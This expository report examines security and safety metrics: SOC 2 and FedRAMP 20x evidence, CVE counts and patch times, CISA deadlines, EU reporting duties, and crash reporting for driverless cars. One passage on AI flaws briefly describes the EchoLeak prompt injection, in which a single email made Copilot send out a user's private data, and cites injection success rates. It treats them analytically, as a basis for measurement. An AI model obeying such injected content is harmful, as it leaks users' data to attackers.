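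### SOC 2 reports and point-in-time authorisation

Commercial buyers of software usually get a SOC 2 report instead of a score. In a Type I report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. It is better evidence than a Type I report, but the period it covers still ends on a fixed date. To cover the months since, the company may write a "bridge letter", its own statement that nothing important has changed.

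Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has assessed the cloud services that federal agencies buy. Under its older process, Rev5, the provider describes its controls in a security plan that often runs to 800 to 1,000 pages or more. An independent assessor audits the controls, and an agency authorises the service. Reassessment is annual (Teuscher, 2025, *Automating the RMF*), so the documents may not match the system's real state for much of the year.

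FedRAMP announced a replacement, 20x, in March 2025 and tested it in two pilots. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the current rules took effect for new 20x certifications on July 4, 2026. They will apply to existing certifications and new Rev5 ones from January 1, 2027, with some exceptions. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027.

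Certification has four classes, from A (the least demanding) to D. A provider can base a Class A application on a SOC 2 Type II report from the past 12 months, but must also address seven of the new indicators (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP warns that writing "see SOC 2 report" is "not particularly helpful" and asks for verified documentation of the audit engagement.

### One indicator, from requirement to evidence

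FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists the 46 requirements that the 20x process is built around. Under one requirement, providers should use secure passwordless logins where feasible, and otherwise strong passwords with *phishing-resistant* multi-factor authentication. This kind of authentication adds a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, that a fake login page can't capture and reuse.

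Suppose a cloud company with 2,000 user accounts wants a Class C certification. It first decides how to show that it meets the requirement and explains this in a *Security Decision Record*, which replaces the long security plan. Class C requires at least two automated methods for each indicator. One program could check every account's settings and count the accounts that still allow login with only a password. Another could search the login records for anyone who had signed in with only a password, which would catch a setting that looks right but doesn't work.

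The company must check its machines at least every three days, and anything that isn't machine-based, such as a written procedure, every three months. It must treat a failed check or a breakdown in the checking process as a vulnerability and respond to it as one. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), even an out-of-date statement in the record counts as a vulnerability.

An independent assessor then examines whether the measures demonstrate the indicator and whether they work. The company supplies the record as readable text and in a structured format that an agency's software can process. For Class C, FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) also requires a summary of each metric over the past 30 days, another covering up to a year, and the daily data behind them.

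Suppose that 1,990 of the 2,000 accounts comply. The company could report that the indicator failed, that it is partly in place, or that 99.5% of accounts meet it. The percentage is the most informative, especially if it was 97% six months ago. But if the ten remaining accounts belong to administrators who can read every customer's data, 99.5% is badly misleading, and the agency needs a separate figure for administrators. The rules let the company choose the metric.

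### Testing more often and measuring a quantity

None of the 46 indicators sets a numerical limit. Most are conditions that a provider either meets or doesn't, such as logging changes to the service or encrypting information. More than half require the provider to "persistently" review something. One requires providers to keep reviewing the effectiveness of their programme for receiving reports of security flaws. A provider could meet that requirement by reviewing the programme every month, even if every review found that it worked badly. The FISMA grades had the same weakness when they gave points for the share of systems reviewed.

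In the pilot rules in *Key Security Indicators* (2025), FedRAMP told providers to set "clear pass/fail criteria" for each indicator. In the 2026 rules, it asks instead for measures and their history, which is a real move towards measurement. Its guidance for providers, also called *Key Security Indicators*, says FedRAMP mostly does not mandate specific numbers but expects metrics and trends.

Frequent pass/fail checks are still valuable. If a protection lapses for 12 days, an assessor checking on one random day of the year has about a 3% chance of catching it, while a check every three days is certain to catch it. An agency can also use repeated checks to estimate how long a protection was down. If four checks in a row fail, the lapse lasted between 9 and 15 days. Over a year, the agency can work out how often each protection failed and how quickly the provider restored it.

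But these numbers measure how reliably a control stays switched on, not how hard the system is to break into. A company that checks a control every three days and passes all year has about 122 passes. Applying the rule of three to those passes would not show that an attacker's chance of success is below 3/122, or 2.5%, because none of the checks was an attack. None of the 46 indicators covers prompt injection, although FedRAMP prioritized AI services in its second pilot. An agency buying an AI service would also need an attack success rate.

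Letting each provider choose its own metrics also makes comparison difficult. FedRAMP tells providers they are competing to show better metrics than their rivals. If one reports the share of accounts that comply and another the share of logins, an agency can't tell which is better, for the reason Chouldechova and colleagues gave about attack success rates. Choosing their own metrics does let engineers measure what matters in their system and avoid producing figures that are meaningless there. Adding one or two common figures for each indicator to the provider's own would keep most of that benefit.

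### What the pilots found

In its first pilot, from April to September 2025, FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions and finished reviewing 13. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes approaches ranging from extremely high quality to "terribly confusing". The second pilot drew 14 qualifying submissions for a more demanding level of security. Reviews went faster when providers clearly defined what would count as a failure and when assessors read the code behind the checks. FedRAMP (2026) also reported that assessors were unsure how deep and broad their testing should be. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels would address this problem for AI audits.

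Teuscher's field study describes the first pilot from the perspective of a participant who led submissions for several products and had earlier been through a Rev5 assessment. The work took one or two full-time engineers, who used AI tools and built on previous audits. They gathered most of the evidence automatically, and a machine-readable file replaced the long written narrative. Teuscher found the process faster and cheaper than Rev5, and argued that the system is succeeding when a company accurately reports an indicator as partly met, even if companies worry that such a report will make them fail.

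This is useful evidence about cost and effort, but it comes from one participant with no comparison group, and it does not measure whether the products became harder to attack. Teuscher's conclusion also suggests that there were still few quantitative measures, since it describes automated evidence as an opportunity to quantify the remaining risk "beyond the simple metric of KSI implementation status", meaning whether each indicator is in place.

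FedRAMP's goal for 20x was to automate the validation of at least 80% of requirements. Schellman, a firm that carries out these assessments and so has a commercial interest in them, says that most providers are currently only "partially automated". Its assessors must describe in detail where automation exists and whether its results are accurate.

FedRAMP concluded from the first pilot that the new approach improved "confidence and overall security", but its recap gives no figures on attacks or incidents to support the security claim. While Rev5 and 20x certifications coexist, FedRAMP could gather better evidence by comparing how often services of each type suffer a serious incident. However, providers with modern, automated systems are more likely to choose 20x and might have had fewer incidents anyway. Following the same services before and after they switch would partly solve that problem.

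## Vulnerability counts and patch times

Buyers often judge a software vendor by how many security flaws have been disclosed in its products and how quickly it fixed them. The count is easy to look up but is usually a poor guide to security. The time to fix is more useful if the vendor can't choose when the measurement starts and ends.

### How a flaw becomes a CVE entry

Someone who finds a security flaw in a product normally reports it to the vendor. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme authorises several hundred organisations to number such flaws and publish an entry for each, describing the flaw and the versions it affects. These organisations include many large vendors, which number the flaws in their own products. A vendor that finds a flaw itself can fix it in a routine update without ever publishing an entry.

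Most entries have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a program, without a password or any action by the user, scores 9.8. If the attacker needs local access to the machine, an otherwise identical flaw scores 8.4. The score reflects how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage could follow. It doesn't measure how likely anyone is to try, so a flaw scored 9.8 may never do harm if attackers aren't interested in the program.

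### Equal flaws, unequal scrutiny

Suppose two vendors each sell a product with 200 flaws. The first pays outsiders, who find 120 flaws in a year, and the vendor fixes and publishes them all. Hardly anyone examines the second product. Its vendor finds 20 flaws, fixes them all and publishes ten. The first vendor has 12 times as many CVE entries, but its product has 80 flaws left, while the second vendor's has 180.

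Two teams searching separately can help distinguish the number of flaws in a product from the effort spent finding them. If one team finds 40 flaws and another finds 50, with ten in common, the second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If the second team also found a quarter of all the flaws, the product has about 200. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same flaws, for instance because they use the same AI model.

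Counts also depend on how a vendor packages its software. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, counted 76 in Apple's iOS between 2019 and 2021 but only six in Android on Google's Pixel phones. Schoen (2022) attributes the difference to packaging. Apple updates iMessage and Safari as part of iOS, so flaws in them count towards the iOS total, while many Android apps are updated separately. The average times to fix were almost the same, at 70 days for iOS and 72 for Pixel.

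### Project Zero's times to fix

Project Zero gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix before it publishes a flaw, and 14 more days if the fix is nearly ready for release. Vendors took an average of 67 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2019, 54 days for those reported in 2020 and 52 days for those reported in 2021.

About half of that fall comes from a mixed group of more than 40 smaller vendors and projects, whose average fell from 63 days to 29. If that group's average had stayed at 63, the overall average for 2021 would have been 60. Schoen cautions that the group's improvement may reflect a change in which products the researchers examined. Vendors may also respond faster to Project Zero than to other researchers because it has a reputation for reliable reports and will publish the flaw if they miss the deadline.

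The averages also leave out flaws that vendors never fixed. A vendor that fixes nine flaws in 30 days each and a tenth in 300 has an average of 57 days, but if it never fixes the tenth, its average is 30. Publishing the share of flaws still open after 90 days would remove the advantage of leaving a flaw unfixed. Of the flaws that vendors fixed, 84% were fixed within 90 days. Including those that vendors declined to fix or left open past the deadline lowers the share to roughly 80%.

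A ranking by patch time can reverse depending on which event counts as the end of the patching process. For open-source browsers, outsiders can see both when developers add a fix to the public code and when users get it.

| Browser software | Days from report to public fix | Days from public fix to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Firefox | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
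| WebKit (used in Safari) | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

WebKit fixes flaws faster than Firefox if patch time ends at the public fix, but takes almost twice as long if it ends at release. The release date matters more to users, especially since attackers can study the public fix and exploit the flaw before users get the update. The release date still doesn't show when users install the update.

A vendor can also shorten its published patch time by counting from the day its engineers confirm a flaw instead of the day it was reported. If confirmation takes 20 days, the published time will be 20 days shorter. Project Zero avoids this problem because it knows when it sent each report.

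### CISA's list of exploited flaws

Since 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Under the original directive, BOD 22-01, federal agencies had to fix newly listed flaws within two weeks, or within six months for older ones. SecurityWeek reported that agencies also had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

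In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued directive BOD 26-04, which also sets deadlines for unlisted flaws. The deadline depends on the answers to four yes-or-no questions. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations, condensed here.

| Exposed to the internet? | Can attackers automate the attack? | Control gained | Deadline if unlisted | Deadline if listed |
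|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial or total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

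The check for intruders covers break-ins that happened before the patch, which patch times don't measure. An agency that is breached on the first day and patches on the second has met the deadline but may still have an intruder.

Taking a machine off the internet can extend an agency's deadline for patching an unlisted flaw from three days to 60. This is legitimate because it makes the machine harder to reach. Recording the machine as unexposed while leaving it online would extend the deadline without making anyone safer. According to Automox, which sells patching software, CISA therefore treats an asset as exposed unless the agency can show otherwise. The deadline runs from when CISA lists the flaw or the agency finds it on a machine, whichever comes first. For an unlisted flaw, it runs only from when the agency finds it, so an agency that scans less often faces fewer deadlines. The State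 Department's iPost score had a similar weakness.

Agencies may also have to answer some of the questions themselves. Garrity writes in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA's own ratings cover only 45.8% of CVE entries. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells ratings for the rest. An agency under pressure could rate the control an attacker gains as partial instead of total.

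Organisations generally fix listed flaws faster than unlisted ones. In 2024 Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, found a median fix time of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 for others. This doesn't show that listing caused the difference, because listed flaws tend to be more serious and get more publicity.

More recent figures come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which CISA officials cited in support of the directive. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organisations fully fixed 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, and the median time rose to 43 days. That median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations fixed, since they fixed fewer than half of those listed. The lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean that they fixed fewer flaws, because the number listed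 may have grown. For example, fixing 38 of 100 flaws one year and 39 of 150 the next would also lower the percentage from 38% to 26%.

Still, 43 days is a long time when attackers can exploit a flaw within four days of its publication, as happened with BeyondTrust software in February 2026. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next major upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them yet. Agencies have to meet the new deadlines from December 7, so there is no compliance record yet to check his predictions against.

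The list also leaves out some exploited flaws. The Next Web reported that attackers had used two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, to steal login details and install cryptocurrency-mining software. Neither flaw was on the list. Evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw becomes public, so a recent count of exploited flaws is likely to rise.

### The Secure by Design pledge

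In May 2024, CISA asked software companies to pledge that they would show measurable progress on seven goals within a year. Industrial Cyber's *68 software manufacturers commit to CISA’s Secure by Design pledge* lists the goals:

- multi-factor authentication
- default passwords
- reducing entire classes of vulnerability
- security patches
- a policy on vulnerability disclosure
- CVE entries
- evidence of intrusions

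The number of companies that had signed CISA's pledge grew from 68 at first to 367 by June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). But CISA lets each company decide how to demonstrate progress and which products to start with. Buyers therefore can't easily compare companies' progress, and they have the same problem with the metrics that FedRAMP lets providers choose.

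Six months into CISA's Secure by Design Pledge, Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd, which pays outside researchers to find flaws in its clients' software, criticised some signatories' lack of transparency but credited Google, Tenable and Trend Micro with sharing their progress. ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA’s Secure by Design Pledge* reported that Sophos had also published an update. In September 2024, Google reported that memory-safety flaws, a common type caused by errors in how a program uses memory, had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. This is one of the more informative figures because it measures progress on a whole class of flaw, but a share can also fall because people find more flaws of other kinds, so readers need the count too.

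CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects links to signatories' reports, which makes it easier to see who has published one. CISA's Jack Cable told The Record that officials would not remove companies that fell behind, so "signed the pledge" is a pass/fail claim that a company can keep making even if it falls behind. Cable defended the pledge by saying it had sped up incremental improvements. That may be true, but without common measures outsiders can't tell by how much.

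### AI-assisted discovery and the 2026 counts

The number of CVE entries for 2026 had passed 100,000 by November 18 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, had forecast 66,000 for the whole year (DefectDojo, *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to a study by Google's threat researchers (reported in Greig, 2026).

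AI has made existing flaws much easier to find, so the doubling of disclosures in seven months does not mean that software became twice as flawed. Anthropic's Project Glasswing alone has identified over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says people have probably also become more interested in looking. A few vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, accounted for many of the disclosures in Google's study. CVE totals are now an even worse measure of security than before, but the many fixes should eventually make many products safer if customers install them.

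Google and Rapid7, a security company, differ on whether attacks have also increased. Google found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. Rapid7 found that confirmed exploitation fell slightly to 40 flaws while high-severity disclosures doubled from 4,268 to 8,539 in a year, Cyber Daily reported. The two companies may use different periods and standards of evidence. Exploitation did not grow nearly as fast as disclosure in either count, which supports CISA's decision to stop basing deadlines on severity scores.

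The volume has strained the public records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds information such as severity scores to CVE entries. Annual submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and first-quarter submissions in 2026 were a third higher than a year earlier. In August, NIST asked for ideas on modernising the database for AI-driven research, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026). CISA stopped publishing its weekly bulletin of new flaws on September 28, as *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) had reported it would.

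CISA also published a plan to improve the quality of CVE entries. Experts quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) objected that the agency had not released its baseline measurements. Without them, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the plan works.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines,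 but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

These deadlines measure how fast a company reports a flaw, not how fast it fixes it. A company that takes a year to produce a patch can still send its final report on time, and one that monitors its products badly will become aware of flaws later, so its deadlines will start later. The reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to national response teams, so buyers can't use them to compare vendors. The authorities could publish totals by vendor, including the time from first known exploitation to a fix, without revealing how to exploit any flaw.

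### Why AI flaws fit these records badly

Some AI flaws fit the CVE system well. In 2025, Microsoft assigned a CVE number to EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email could make its Copilot assistant send out a user's private data. Microsoft blocked that route on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything. But Copilot could still be open to other prompt injection attacks, the broader class EchoLeak belongs to, and many AI flaws have no single route to block.

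A CVE entry usually lists the version that fixes a flaw. Retraining a model more often reduces an attack's success rate than eliminates it. The success rate of indirect prompt injection, for example, fell from 3.77% against OpenAI's Sol to 0.21% against Astra, so neither model can be listed as fixed. The developer or deployer may also change a hosted system's filters or settings without renaming the model, so the model's name alone doesn't identify the system that failed.

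The failures are also probabilistic. If an attack works 2% of the time, a developer who tries it 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it succeed and may dismiss the report. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

Finally, one flaw can affect many products. The CVE system has long handled this for shared code: one entry can cover a flawed component used in thousands of programs. With AI, the same attack can work on models from different developers that share no code, and whether it does harm depends on each deployer's tools and filters. If an attack works on two models used in 500 products, people could reasonably count one flaw, two or 500.

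*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a reporting system that deals with some of these problems. Researchers would use a standard form to record the affected system and versions, the flaw's severity and prevalence, and how to reproduce it. Developers would accept reports of a broad range of flaws and legally protect researchers who follow agreed rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer and deployer that might be affected.

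The prevalence field suits probabilistic failures, and the coordination centre suits shared ones. Deciding when a developer has resolved a flaw is harder. One option is to rerun the reported attack, with variations, as many times against the updated system as against the original, and publish both success rates. The time to fix would then be the time from the report until the success rate fell below an agreed level. The number of reports would still be a bad basis for comparing developers, because those that welcome researchers would probably receive the most.

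## Driverless-car disengagement and crash reports

Since 2014, California has required companies testing driverless cars on its public roads to report their crashes. The companies also had to report each year how often their cars stopped driving themselves. A federal order has required crash reports nationwide since 2021. Driverless cars have the longest record of compulsory safety figures of any AI deployment, but much of it is hard to interpret without knowing what each company counted.

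### California's disengagement reports

The California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a switch out of self-driving mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. The second case calls for judgement, because a driver who brakes for a cyclist can't be sure whether the car would have braked on its own.

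Google, whose driverless-car project later became Waymo, replayed its drivers' takeovers in a simulator to decide which had been necessary. Its first report, covering the period to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles. Google acknowledged that its cars had left self-driving mode many thousands of times, but considered most of these switches routine. The car-parts maker Bosch reported 625 disengagements in 935 miles. Readers couldn't tell how much of the gap reflected differences in counting rather than in the cars.

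Later filings show how fast the rates could move.

| Company | Disengagements, 2018 | Miles per disengagement, 2018 | Disengagements, 2019 | Miles per disengagement, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 114 | 11,154 | 110 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 86 | 5,205 | 68 | 12,221 |
| Baidu | 88 | 206 | 6 | 18,050 |

Baidu's miles per disengagement rose 88-fold in a year and overtook Waymo's. But with only six disengagements, the 95% interval for Baidu's 2019 figure runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles, so the data don't show that Baidu was really ahead.

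A company can also improve its disengagement rate by changing where it tests. Suppose a car disengages once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 20,000 miles in the suburbs. If the company splits its miles equally, it averages about 1,900 miles per disengagement. If it keeps the same software but does 90% of its driving in the suburbs, it averages about 6,900.

The companies with the best disengagement figures were among the metric's critics. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that disengagements did not show whether a car was ready for commercial service. Waymo said the same year that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system or how it compared with others. The metric also raises a safety concern, because a test driver who knows that the company wants a low number may hesitate to take over.

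California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) came to agree with much of this. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, it complained of "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations" and supported replacing the reports with ones on safety-relevant situations in which a test driver took over or had to respond to a system failure. The DMV adopted revised rules on April 28, 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the rules expand collision reporting, require data on miles travelled, and let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions. With those powers, the DMV can respond to a worsening rate without having to choose between doing nothing and taking the cars off the road.

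### The federal crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The order requires the manufacturers, developers and operators it names, but not car owners, to report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) distinguishes driverless systems from driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises.

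| What happened in the crash | Driverless system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report for this alone |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000, or less if the company's vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report for this alone |

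The time limit for reporting a crash starts when the company hears of it, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. Outsiders would need the version and the narrative to judge whether an update had fixed a problem. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

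The second amendment, in 2023, included some changes the industry had asked for, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The third took effect on June 16, 2025, and Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says it "significantly eases" some duties. Before the third amendment introduced a damage threshold, companies running driverless cars had to report even trivial contact. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may therefore reflect the threshold instead of better driving.

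*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, indicates the likely size of that effect. The researchers judged that 78% of 736 crashes reported under the earlier rules were too minor for a reasonable person to have told the police. They also had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents because companies had filed updates and duplicates. Nearly all the crash narratives had redactions, and companies had blacked out some completely.

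Crash counts are a poor way to compare companies because, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, companies don't have to report their mileage or fleet size. A company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles has a quarter of the crash rate of one with 10 crashes in 500,000 miles. NHTSA also notes that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it learns of more. This matters most for driver-assistance systems, since private owners may never tell the manufacturer about a crash.

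Companies also fill in the form differently. When a car has no driver, Waymo enters "none" as the operator type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that a search for "none" among crashes from 2021 to 2024 returned 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. An analyst who used those results as a list of driverless crashes would miss Cruise's.

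Crash rates per mile aren't comparable if the two sides count different crashes. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò et al., 2017) used the state's early reports to calculate one crash every 42,017 miles for test cars and about one every 500,000 miles for conventional cars. The test cars' rate was about 12 times as high, but their operators had to report damage of any amount, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes to anyone.

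### A rate ratio, step by step

To make the two sides comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the narratives of the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They kept crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to police, disregarding damage to expensive sensors. Waymo was the only company whose driverless miles they could use, and they excluded freeways, where it wasn't yet running without a driver.

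Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in 49.957 million driverless miles:

64 / 49.957 = 1.28 per million miles.

Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in 221,992 million miles:

901,525 / 221,992 = 4.06 per million miles.

The rate ratio is 1.28 / 4.06, or about 0.32, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

The natural logarithm of the ratio is about −1.154, with a standard error of approximately √(1/64 + 1/901,525), or 0.125. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of −1.399 to −0.909. Converted back from logarithms, this is 0.25 to 0.40, the interval that Teoh and colleagues report. Waymo's rate was therefore 60% to 75% lower than the human rate, allowing only for chance variation. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, so a larger human sample would hardly narrow the interval.

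The choice of which crashes to count matters much more. Of the 372 driverless Waymo incidents in the sample, the researchers considered 25 reportable and 39 possibly reportable. Counting all 372 would make Waymo's rate 83% higher than the human rate, while counting only the 25 would make it 88% lower. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 incidents they set aside. That seems unlikely, since only 16% of the incidents they judged unreportable across all companies showed any sign of police involvement.

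Jang had an AI model apply a similar rule and found that 26.8% of comparable incidents were reportable or possibly reportable, while Teoh and colleagues found 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its rate would still be 61% lower.

### Waymo's own figures and its human benchmark

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

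| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. As Jang summarises them, the first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. A second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. A separate peer-reviewed study of insurance claims over 3.8 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re, found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims.

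Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates. It raises the injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's injury rate would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%. The share of unreported crashes may vary by city, but the estimate would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion that Waymo's injury rate is lower.

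Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. The benchmark for a robotaxi that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be five. If the robotaxi's rate is four, it looks worse than human drivers before the adjustment and better afterwards.

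This adjustment probably explains much of the disagreement about San Francisco's human crash rate. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. They used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's injury rate is 90% lower in its own comparison and 76% lower in theirs. Waymo's method is better for estimating how its cars compare with people driving on the same streets, but it involves more modelling, so independent researchers have good reason to keep publishing the simpler comparison.

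Another easy mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo's figures are for its own crashed vehicles, so they have to be compared with the crashed-vehicle rate for human drivers.

### Criticisms of the comparison

Some critics argue that the average human driver is a low bar. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) called "safer than humans" better than nothing but "still an unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it doesn't make a system "safe". Waymo replies that comparison with the average shows its effect on current roads, and that nobody has reliable data on how many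 miles sober drivers cover. A later insurance study covering 25 million miles partly answers the objection, because Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent car models. The average is the right benchmark for asking whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether Waymo could reasonably prevent more of the remaining crashes.

Critics also note that many of the cars are empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of crashes involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of human crashes, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. Empty cars therefore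 can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, although the traffic added by their extra trips could offset some of that advantage.

Waymo's headline figures also combine every software version since it began driverless service. Data from 271 million older miles could hide the effect of a recent update that made the cars less safe. Waymo says splitting the data would make the results less certain, which is true for serious injuries. But it has had more than 180 injury crashes, enough to publish an injury rate for each year with a useful confidence interval.

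These arguments are possible because Waymo publishes its miles and lists the federal report number for each crash, so outsiders can check the counts. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report miles by month, location and type of operation. Until that happens, Waymo's record is little help in judging its competitors. The reports also depend on companies disclosing crashes fully. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and NHTSA later announced a settlement with Cruise for failing to report the crash fully.

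### What Tesla publishes

Tesla's main figures are for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that a human has to watch. They measure the driver and the software together, so they can't show how the software would perform alone. Tesla counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the US and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is one every 5.3 million miles. Electrek reported that Tesla compares this with one every 660,000 miles for the average US driver, which would make Tesla's rate 88% lower.

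The advantage is smaller when the system is compared with similar cars. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, compares it with manually driven Teslas that had active safety features. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with the system, depending on the type of road. Much of the 88% advantage therefore probably comes from differences in the cars, the drivers and the methods of counting.

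Even the closer comparison has a problem, because drivers choose when to use the system and may switch it off when driving gets difficult. Tesla counts a collision if the system was on within five seconds of the crash, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*. The federal order uses 30 seconds. A crash that happens ten seconds after the driver takes over therefore meets the federal time limit but doesn't count in Tesla's rate. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, concluded that none of the safety claims Tesla published that November stood up to scrutiny.

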